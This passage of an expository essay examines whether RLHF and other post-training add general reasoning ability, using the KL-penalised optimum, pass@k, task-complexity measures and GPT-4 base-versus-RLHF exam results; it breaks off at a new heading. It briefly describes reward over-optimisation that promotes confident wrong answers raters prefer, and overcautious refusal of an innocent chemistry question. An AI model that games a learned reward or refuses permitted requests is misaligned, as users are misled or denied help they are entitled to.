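# Capability gains outside frontier training, and whether RLHF changes general problem-solving ability

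## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build assistants from these models in two phases. The first, pretraining on trillions of words from web pages, books and code, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second, post-training, covers all later training and turns the base model into a product that answers questions, writes programs and declines some requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference training, is the part of post-training that moves a model towards answers people prefer.

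Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from each phase of training, and the answers to two questions depend on that disagreement. The first is whether a language model can become more capable without the post-training that frontier laboratories (the makers of the most capable models) run, through changes to its architecture, the computation it uses to answer, or the software around it. The second is whether RLHF improves a model's general reasoning, weakens it, or only changes which of its existing abilities show.

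The two questions are linked by what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the elicitation interpretation of post-training. It holds that the base model already contains most of what the finished model can do, and that post-training amplifies the useful behaviour. If so, a well-chosen prompt, a few hundred attempts or better tools might bring out the same abilities without training, and RLHF could change which abilities a model displays without adding new ones. If post-training teaches new abilities, those substitutes reach their limits sooner. Lambert, who built several open post-training recipes, expects the elicitation view to hold for light post-training and to fail for the compute-heavy kind now common at the frontier.

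The two questions are less closely linked than they seem, though. A search tool supplies facts that no base model contained, and a better architecture changes the base model, so either could raise capability even if the elicitation view were false.

### How a frontier model is made

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually comes next in a text. Lambert (2026) reports in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. He gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with "George W. Bush" but then runs on into scraps of web text about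 governors and executive orders. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers with the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers by training on them with the same next-token objective as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this stage and the two after it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

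The second stage of their recipe builds a reward model. People compare answers to the same prompt $x$ and say which they prefer, and a separate model learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption ties scores to choices through the difference between them:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict that people choose each answer half the time, a gap of 1 predicts that they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The scores measure preference and don't separately measure correctness, so a confident wrong answer scores well if the raters liked it.

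Preference training then uses the reward model in place of the raters. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can wander into odd text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

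$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the stage (normally the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL term is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers from the model in training. An answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time and the model in training gives 50% of the time contributes log 50, or about 3.9, each time it appears. The objective has an exact optimum, and the mathematical arguments about RLHF start from it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, optimizes the same objective directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and also counts as preference training.

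Most recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check such as a matching final answer or a passed test. Its place among the training stages varies. The Tülu 3 recipe puts it last. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through a large RLVR stage, then more SFT, then a final stage that mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from the chip company Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) run RLHF straight after SFT and follow it with separate stages for instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. Several developers now train a set of specialists and distil them into one final model. These stages now use substantial compute, though R1's reinforcement learning still took only about 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million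 for pretraining, by Lambert's figures. He also notes that the makers of the most complex models do not release full details of their training. Outsiders comparing commercial models therefore see the combined result of all the stages.

After training, the model reaches users inside a harness, the software that surrounds it. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's jobs as prompting, context management, tool use and execution logic. The harness determines, for instance, which documents the model sees, whether it can run the code it writes, and what happens after an error. Inference-time compute, the computation used while the model answers, can also vary while the weights stay fixed, because the model can write a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts.

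### RLHF and RLVR

Writers often mistake results on RLVR for results on RLHF, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse because the training process is nearly the same. In both, the model produces whole answers, each answer gets a score, and the same family of algorithms updates the weights. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, presents it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model.

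That substitution changes what training maximises. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier as a function that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, so training maximises the expected share of correct answers. RLHF maximises a learned estimate of what people like. This estimate tracks correctness only as far as the raters noticed it, and hard optimisation against it can raise the score while the answers get worse. A verifier is much less vulnerable to this problem, but it exists only for tasks with checkable answers, and it will pass a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Lambert's comparison identifies over-optimisation as the main difficulty of RLHF and generalisation to tasks outside the training set as the main difficulty of RLVR.

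So a result about RLVR does not apply to RLHF without further argument. If directly rewarding correct mathematics failed to make new problems solvable, it would be a little surprising if rewarding pleasing answers did, although RLHF also covers kinds of task that RLVR never touches. If RLVR did teach new mathematics, nothing would follow about RLHF, which lacks the signal that did the teaching. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability or merely concentrates it, which Yue and colleagues did much to start, is mostly about RLVR.

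People also use "RLHF" loosely, sometimes to mean post-training as a whole. That habit dates from 2023, when RLHF was the best-known part of post-training. Much of the "human" feedback now comes from other models.

### What "independent" can mean

A claim that some improvement is independent of the frontier training pipeline can have at least three meanings, and they come apart in practice.

"Outside frontier training" may mean that no weights change. Kim and colleagues formalize this for harnesses as revising a harness $H$ to raise the expected score of $H$ paired with a fixed model $M$. The gain needs no further training, but $M$ may come from one of the most expensive training runs in the world.

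"Outside frontier training" may mean that the improvement can be discovered without frontier-scale compute. A university group can find a better network layer or optimiser in small runs. Using it in a frontier model still takes a frontier training run, and the benefit may shrink or grow at larger scale.

Or it may mean that no frontier model is needed at any point, so someone with a modest open model can both find the gain and benefit from it. This is the strictest meaning, and it has the largest consequences for who can advance capabilities.

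*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the standard survey of low-compute improvements, includes methods on different sides of these distinctions. It groups what it calls post-training enhancements under tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that structure a model's reasoning), choice among candidate solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Some of these enhancements involve further training, though not expensive retraining. Adding solved examples to a prompt leaves the model's parameters (weights) unchanged. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had its weights changed by fine-tuning to call a calculator and a search engine, which took only about 0.1% of the pretraining compute. The survey also includes InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF.

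Gains in smaller models can also depend indirectly on a frontier model. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and fixed weights solve the tasks, while Claude Opus 5, a large commercial model from Anthropic, acts as the agent that rewrites their harness code. The same dependence arises when a small model trains on explanations that a larger one wrote.

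### What "orthogonal" can mean

The other claim is that RLHF is orthogonal to capability. In geometry, orthogonal directions are at right angles. Some people who make this claim about RLHF mean the word almost literally, while others mean something weaker or different.

In its simplest form, the claim that RLHF doesn't change general problem-solving ability means that a model's capability scores stay the same after preference training. Anyone with the model from before and after this training can test that on a benchmark. But the scores can also stay the same by coincidence, for example if the model gets worse at reasoning but gains as many points because its answers are now in a format the grading script can parse.

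The geometric reading concerns the weights. Write $g$ for the gradient of a capability score (how the score responds to a small change in each weight) and $\Delta$ for the change that preference training makes to the weights. The score changes by approximately $g \cdot \Delta$, which is zero when the two are at right angles, but this approximation holds only for small $\Delta$. A score averaged over many tasks can also have $g \cdot \Delta = 0$ while performance improves on some tasks and worsens on others, so a convincing case needs $\Delta$ to be at right angles to the gradient for each task.

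On the third reading, preference training selects among abilities the model already has and creates no new ones. *LIMA* (2023), which Lambert quotes to disagree with it, called a strong version of this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which is the claim that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. Scores can still change a lot if this is true. A model that solves a problem one time in ten before training and nine times in ten afterwards has a much higher score but, on this reading, no new ability. A jump on a benchmark after RLHF would therefore refute the claim that scores don't change, but not the claim that preference training only selects among existing abilities.

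### pass@1, pass@k, elicitation and expansion

To test the selection claim one needs a measure of what a model can do at all, separate from how reliably it does it. The usual choice is pass@k. Let $p$ be the probability that a model solves a given task in one attempt. Then pass@1 is $p$, and if the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

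If a model solves a task 5% of the time, 20 attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so pass@20 is about 64%. Real tasks vary widely in $p$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming exercises on which a 12-billion-parameter model has single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the same formula, pass@20 is nearly 100% for the easiest exercise, about 98% for the middle one and about 10% for the hardest.

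Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples per task (200 in their case), count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no success. They average this over the tasks. The tempting alternative is to put the observed rate $c/n$ into the simple formula, and it gives answers that are too low on average. With 20 samples of the 5% task, the shortcut reports about 48% for pass@20 where the truth is 64%, mainly because 36% of the time the sample contains no success at all and the estimate falls to zero.

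Pass@k can distinguish between models that have the same average score on a benchmark. Suppose one model solves each of 100 tasks 5% of the time, while another always solves five of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 5%, but the first has a pass@20 of 64% and the second still has 5%.

Kim and colleagues use this contrast to define elicitation as making success more frequent on tasks the model could already sometimes solve, and expansion as making the model able to solve some tasks that were out of reach. Any claim about which one occurred has to include the number of attempts. If training lifts a task from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in three, the change looks like expansion to anyone who tried 20 times beforehand (a 0.2% chance of seeing a success) and like elicitation to anyone who tried 20,000 times (86%). Yue and colleagues concede that enough random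 tokens would eventually spell out any solution, but argue that the comparison is meaningful at practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

Guessing inflates pass@k. Blind choice among four options gives a pass@20 above 99%, and guessing also raises scores on mathematics problems with short numerical answers, though by less. Yue and colleagues therefore check a subset of the written reasoning by hand. The problem is smaller for code, since few programs pass a full set of tests by luck. Pass@k may also be much higher than the score a user gets in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that it equals the score of a system in which an oracle who has seen the tests picks the best of the $k$ samples. A user without an oracle has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

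### Compute-equivalent gain and alignment tax

Improvements of different kinds show up on different benchmarks, and ten points on one may be worth more than ten on another. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute $C$, they estimate the compute $C'$ it would need to perform as well without the improvement as it does with it. The gain is $C'/C$, so a gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on that benchmark as much as multiplying the training compute by five would have.

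The unit is a rough one. More pretraining tends to help on nearly everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic, so a gain of 5 from a calculator does not make a model as capable overall as one trained with five times the compute. The gain also depends on the model family and the scale at which it is measured. Often only a lower bound is available. If a small model with a tool beats a plain model that took 20 times the compute, the gain exceeds 20 by some unknown amount. Where extra pretraining barely raises a score, almost any improvement produces an enormous gain.

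An alignment tax is the capability a model loses when it is made to behave as people want; a negative tax is a gain. Ouyang and colleagues use the term for training that lowers performance on other tasks. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already used it more widely, covering any capability lost when a long prompt of example conversations is added, with no change to the weights. More recently, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) distinguishes a "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability, from a broader "safety cost", the loss of usefulness on harmless requests. Refusing an innocent chemistry question, for example, is a safety cost even if the model has lost no reasoning ability.

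The size of an alignment tax depends on which model the aligned model is compared with. A comparison with the base model also counts the effects of SFT, so isolating the effect of the preference stage requires a comparison with the SFT model.

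## What the mathematics of preference training permits

People who doubt that RLHF adds ability often argue from the exact optimum of its objective, where the trained model's probabilities are the old model's probabilities multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. An answer that the old model never gives therefore stays at zero, however high its reward. This is a theorem, but it is unclear how far it limits real models, because they differ in several ways from the model in the theorem.

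### Deriving the optimum

The sigmoid rule that ties reward scores to people's choices is called the Bradley-Terry model. It predicts that the odds of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ are $\exp(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ to 1. The reward model is trained by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one question changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that it doesn't change the optimal model either. The scores can rank one wrong answer above another without indicating that both are wrong.

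Written out for a single prompt $x$, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \right]$$

The penalty guards against errors in the reward model, preserves variety in the answers, and makes the optimisation problem well-posed, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

To find the optimum, define a candidate distribution

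$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that in place of $r$ in the objective and the reference model cancels, leaving

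$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and gets uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ makes the formula easier to read, because $Z$ drops out:

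$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the model's old odds of producing $a$ rather than $b$ by the raters' odds of preferring $a$ to $b$. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by the square of the raters' odds.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. At $\beta = 0.5$ every correct answer gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.39. The correct share becomes $0.739/(0.739 + 0.9)$, or about 0.45. Rarer answers and weaker penalties give very different results:

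| Starting probability of a correct answer | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | under 0.000000001% | 0.000002% | 0.05% |

So "it only reweights" can describe anything from an unnoticeable change to making a one-in-a-million answer the model's usual one. The penalty grows slowly with rarity. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of RLVR, shows that if correct answers start with total probability $c$, the smallest KL divergence at which the model always answers correctly is $-\log c$. That is 2.3 for the one-in-ten answer and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million answer, which is 100,000 times rarer but requires only six times the divergence. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers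 among those the reference model can give (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Training may never reach the optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of classical RLHF, only approximates it and learns from answers that the model writes during training. A one-in-a-million answer will probably not appear in a run with tens of thousands of samples, and if it doesn't, PPO has no reward for it to learn from. Besides the probabilities that determine the optimum, the result of practical training depends on luck in sampling and on whether easier successes lead towards the rare one.

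The example also depends on correct answers scoring highest, which a verifier guarantees but a reward model doesn't. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and a confident, well-written wrong answer 30% of the time, and raters prefer the wrong one, so it gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, the wrong answer rises to 76% and the correct one falls to about 3%. With a correctness reward, the same formula would have raised the correct answer to 45%.

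### The argument that reweighting cannot add ability

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) turn this formula into a general claim about RLHF. They treat the answers people prefer as samples from an improved version of the base model, and the rejected answers as samples from a degraded version. Training moves the model towards the first and away from the second, as in contrastive learning. The improved version is a reweighting of the reference model. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. If the reference model gives that answer zero probability, so does every reweighting, whatever the reward model. They conclude that RLHF amplifies reasoning patterns already in the base model and doesn't create new ones.

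They offer this as a theoretical explanation for what Yue and colleagues measured in models trained with RLVR. Moving between RLHF and RLVR is reasonable at this level of abstraction because they differ mainly in what the reward means, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) also find in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Treating the reference model as the base model is less safe. The reference in RLHF is normally the SFT model, so the theorem doesn't cover what SFT added before preference training began.

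The bigger problem is the definition of capacity. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite string that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too, as Wu and colleagues point out. Take a network with random weights that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens. It will write any particular 100-token proof with probability $10^{-500}$. That is hopeless, but it isn't zero, so by the definition of Lv and colleagues the untrained network already has the capacity to prove the theorem. RLHF adds no capacity in this sense, and neither does pretraining. (Exact zeros do arise when a sampling rule discards unlikely tokens, but that is a setting someone can change.)

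Wu and colleagues use a more practical definition, counting a question as accessible to a model if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$. Reweighting can make new questions accessible in this sense, because it can lift a success rate above the threshold. If a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. A model that starts at that bound would solve the question 89% of the time at the exact optimum for $\beta = 0.1$. Someone who had watched all 8,192 failures would reasonably call this a new ability, even though it came from reweighting alone.

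They also prove that if the reward is correctness and each question gets its own exact reweighting, the chance of success never falls on any question, so pass@k can't fall for any $k$. The relative probabilities of different correct solutions don't change, since all are multiplied by the same factor. This makes it hard to use the reweighting formula to explain why reinforcement learning narrows a model. When trained models fall behind their base models at large $k$, the training must have done something other than reweight each question exactly.

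The derivation of the optimum assumes that the model can take any distribution on each prompt, independently of the others. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that changes its answers to one question also changes its answers to others, which the formula doesn't account for. For example, learning to substitute a result back into the equation on algebra problems may also raise success on physics problems that weren't in the training data. But training can also make some answers worse if a habit that works on most prompts replaces one that a few prompts needed.

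Training can omit the KL penalty, which Wu and colleagues describe as optional in RLVR. Without it, $\beta$ is zero and the formula no longer applies. Any distribution over the highest-scoring answers is then optimal, including one that uses only answers the reference model almost never gave. Training still starts from the reference model and draws its first samples from it, but the objective no longer keeps the trained model close to it.

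Keeping the penalty but resetting the reference model has a similar effect. ProRL, a recipe for long RLVR runs that Wu and colleagues tested, does this periodically. If each round reached its exact optimum, the factors would multiply, and five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would equal one round at $\beta = 0.1$. That would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer from practically nothing to 2%, even though each round looks conservative.

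The remaining part of the argument is about search. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce what the model writes during training, so the model must occasionally succeed, or at least partly succeed and earn some reward. The theorem doesn't determine how often this must happen, which depends in practice on the sampling budget and on how well progress on one problem carries over to the next.

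### What shared strategies can cost

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Liu (2026) tries to work out the downsides of sharing across prompts for an idealised update. Liu did not train a language model. The preprint supplements its theorems with checks on simulated tables of success rates and an interpretation of one set of published curves.

In Liu's model, a language model has a fixed stock of solution strategies. On every prompt it draws strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that strategy then solves prompt $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$. So the chance of success on the prompt, and the average over all prompts, are

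$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}, \qquad \text{pass@}1 = \sum_j w_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the average success of strategy $j$ over all prompts. Training leaves the success rates $q_{xj}$ alone and changes only the mix of strategies:

$$w_j(\tau) \propto w_j(0)\, \exp(\tau f_j)$$

This is the same exponential formula as before, with strategies in place of answers, average success in place of reward, and training time $\tau$ in place of $1/\beta$. The important difference is that all prompts share one mix of strategies.

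A small case shows what follows. Strategy A always solves nine prompts out of ten and never the tenth. Strategy B solves only the tenth. A model that begins with a 50/50 mix solves each prompt half the time, so pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@20 is almost exactly 1. Because A has the higher average, training shifts the mix towards it:

| Mix of A and B | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
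| 75 / 25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

At 99/1 the model solves the tenth prompt 1% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds only 18% of the time. The original model scores higher with four or more attempts per prompt. The trained model still has the ability, though, because its score returns to nearly 1.00 with a thousand attempts per prompt.

Liu's central theorem assumes exclusive specialisation, which means that each strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can. Because the strategies' weights add up to one, any training that changes the mix must take weight from at least one strategy. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers success on the prompts that only this strategy solves. More generally, a gain without a loss is impossible if and only if every prompt can be given a positive weight such that all strategies have the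 same weighted success. In the example, counting the tenth prompt nine times meets this condition, because A and B then both score nine.

Liu needs a second assumption to show that the base model wins at large $k$, because a loss on some prompt isn't enough. This assumption, fine coverage, says that only strategies with below-average success can solve the prompts that are hardest for the base model. Training reduces the weight of all those strategies, so the hardest prompts become even harder. With many attempts, both models solve the easy prompts and the comparison depends on the hardest ones, so the base model must eventually do better.

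The preprint includes counterexamples that show why these assumptions matter. Even if each strategy is the best on some prompt, shifting weight between strategies can raise average success without lowering it on any prompt. In one example, the first strategy solves three prompts at rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the second at 0.9, 1 and 0.5, and the third at 0.96, 0.96 and 1. Moving from a 60/40 mix of the first two strategies to the third alone leaves success on the first prompt at 0.96, raises it from 0.94 to 0.96 on the second, and doubles it from 0.5 to 1 on the third. Average success rises by 0.173. The third strategy can replace the other two without lowering success on any prompt because it is nearly as good as they are on the prompts where they are best.

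Fine coverage can also fail while exclusive specialisation holds. If the hardest prompts have a backup among the generally successful strategies, some prompt elsewhere still loses, but the curves need not cross. In simulations of this regime, Liu reports no crossings in 400 cases in the main text but crossings in 15% of cases in the appendix, so the boundary is not perfectly sharp even within the model. If each prompt had its own independent mix of strategies, success could only rise on every prompt and no reversal would occur. In the two-strategy example, a model that recognised the tenth prompt and used B there would reach a pass@1 of 1.00 without losing success on any prompt.

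Real networks fall somewhere between using one mix of strategies for every prompt and a separate mix for each. Their choice of method depends on the prompt, and training could improve that choice. Liu's update excludes this by construction. It also excludes training that improves a strategy or combines two into a third, since the success rates never change. The preprint concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the model contains no mechanism that could have widened it. A smaller technical problem is that the appendix assumes every strategy has some success on every prompt, which contradicts exclusive specialisation. Replacing the zeros with small success rates avoids the contradiction for the first theorem.

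The trade-off is still plausible, and it explains how a pass@k reversal could happen even though exact reweighting of each question would make one impossible. The trade-off also needn't be large. In the table, going from 50/50 to 90/10 captures most of the possible gain in pass@1 and lowers pass@20 by about one point. Most of the loss in pass@20 comes from going beyond 90/10.

For RLHF, the same model gives a weaker guarantee. The quantity in the exponent would be how much raters like each strategy's answers, averaged over prompts. If raters prefer the answers of a less accurate strategy, pass@1 falls as well. Tasks that only an unpopular strategy can solve would then be solved less often, whether or not anything else improved.

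### The superficial alignment hypothesis, restated in bytes

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis of *LIMA* (2023) is an older, less mathematical version of the same idea. Its main evidence was a pretrained model that became good at following instructions after training on 1,000 examples. If the hypothesis holds, a small set of examples should be enough to bring out what the model learned in pretraining, and this was roughly true for conversational style.

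Raghavendra and colleagues replied in 2024 with *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They read the hypothesis as predicting that performance on a task should level off after a few examples, and found that on many tasks it keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. This result counts against the claim that post-training only teaches format, but it doesn't show that the later examples taught something new, since a model might need many examples before it uses an existing skill reliably.

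In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert accepts much of the intuition behind *LIMA* but rejects the word "superficial". He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car that starts the season with its chassis and engine settled and gains most of its speed from a year of work on aerodynamics. His team raised one small model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 by changing post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. The main counterexample is OpenMathInstruct 2, where scores kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples. Lambert argues that most of that gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics prompts can reach much higher scores. That is easier to explain if the base model had already learned the mathematics than if the training had to supply it. He grants that post-training can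 teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, because the pretraining data are so large that it is usually safer to assume the model has already been trained on it.

Arguments like these are hard to resolve while "knowledge" and "capability" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

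$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program includes whatever prompt, training data or extra weights it needs. The model's own weights and standard software libraries don't count. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks which would otherwise require a very long program require only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

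This measure avoids the problem with the zero-probability definition. A random network gives every answer some probability, but no short program can make it perform well. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach with the open model Olmo3 7B was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. The measure also shows why generalisation matters so much. Picking out a one-in-a-million answer from a model's distribution takes only about 20 bits for one question. But a program that did this separately for every question would grow without limit as questions were added, so a short program has to contain something that works across the whole task.

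Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the experiments search for short ones and report upper bounds. These programs add a compressed prompt, fine-tune the model on a compressed set of examples, or add a small set of weights. With a minimal prompt, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little.

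Reaching a pretrained model's best score can take a far longer program. For Olmo3 7B, the shortest successful programs were about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of instruction following. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly enough to store a complete new set of weights at two bytes per weight. It is a stretch to call this "access" to an existing ability, although the search may have missed a shorter program.

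In the post-trained versions of these models, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, and the authors conclude that strong performance requires less than a kilobyte. Post-training had thus shortened the program needed from megabytes or gigabytes to about the length of a short prompt. It had also raised the best score that any program reached. For SmolLM3, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. If post-training only elicited existing abilities, these gains would have to be explained by the limits of the search.

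Two things weaken the result as evidence about RLHF. Both models were post-trained on data for GSM8K and IFEval, which the authors acknowledge could explain part of the drop. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of SFT or verifiable rewards.

Even if the elicitation account is right and everything a post-trained model does was already somewhere in its base model, post-training greatly changes what people can do with a model by making abilities easier to reach. It supplies what would otherwise take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, along with the data, hardware and skill to find that program. The reweighting formula supports the same conclusion. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to about 2% creates no ability by the strict definition, but it cuts the average number of attempts needed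 by someone who can check answers from a million to about 46. Best-of-n selection, which draws several answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that scores highest, becomes practical only at the higher rate.

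## Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions

If post-training mainly makes existing abilities easier to elicit, a base model given enough help with a test's format should score about as well as its tuned version. Developers have released many models in both forms, and researchers have compared the pairs on exams, mathematics problems and predictions of human behaviour. These comparisons cover finished models far larger than most academic groups could train. Their weakness is that the two versions usually differ by several stages of training, and researchers often test them in different ways.

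### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI published the best-known comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report tested the GPT-4 base model and the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability". The multiple-choice prompts contained worked examples with explanations, which showed the base model what an answer should look like.

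Of the 28 exam scores, 13 rose and 15 fell, some by more than 10 points. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of these swings are probably noise, because the exams are short. The 12-point rise on the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, comes from three more correct answers out of 25, and the fall in AP Microeconomics comes from four fewer out of 30. Treating the 28 differences as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +3 points for the average change. This rules out a large general gain or loss on this kind of exam, but a loss of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

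OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of sampling answers to them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. It did report one large change on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can separate true statements from popular falsehoods. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model was much better. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the RLHF data. The 92.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, came from the base model, although OpenAI had included some GSM8K training problems in GPT-4's training data.

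The report uses "RLHF" and "post-training" interchangeably for the difference between the base and tuned models, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning. It also describes only one model, from 2023, whose post-training predates the heavy use of verifiable rewards.

### Calibration and variety

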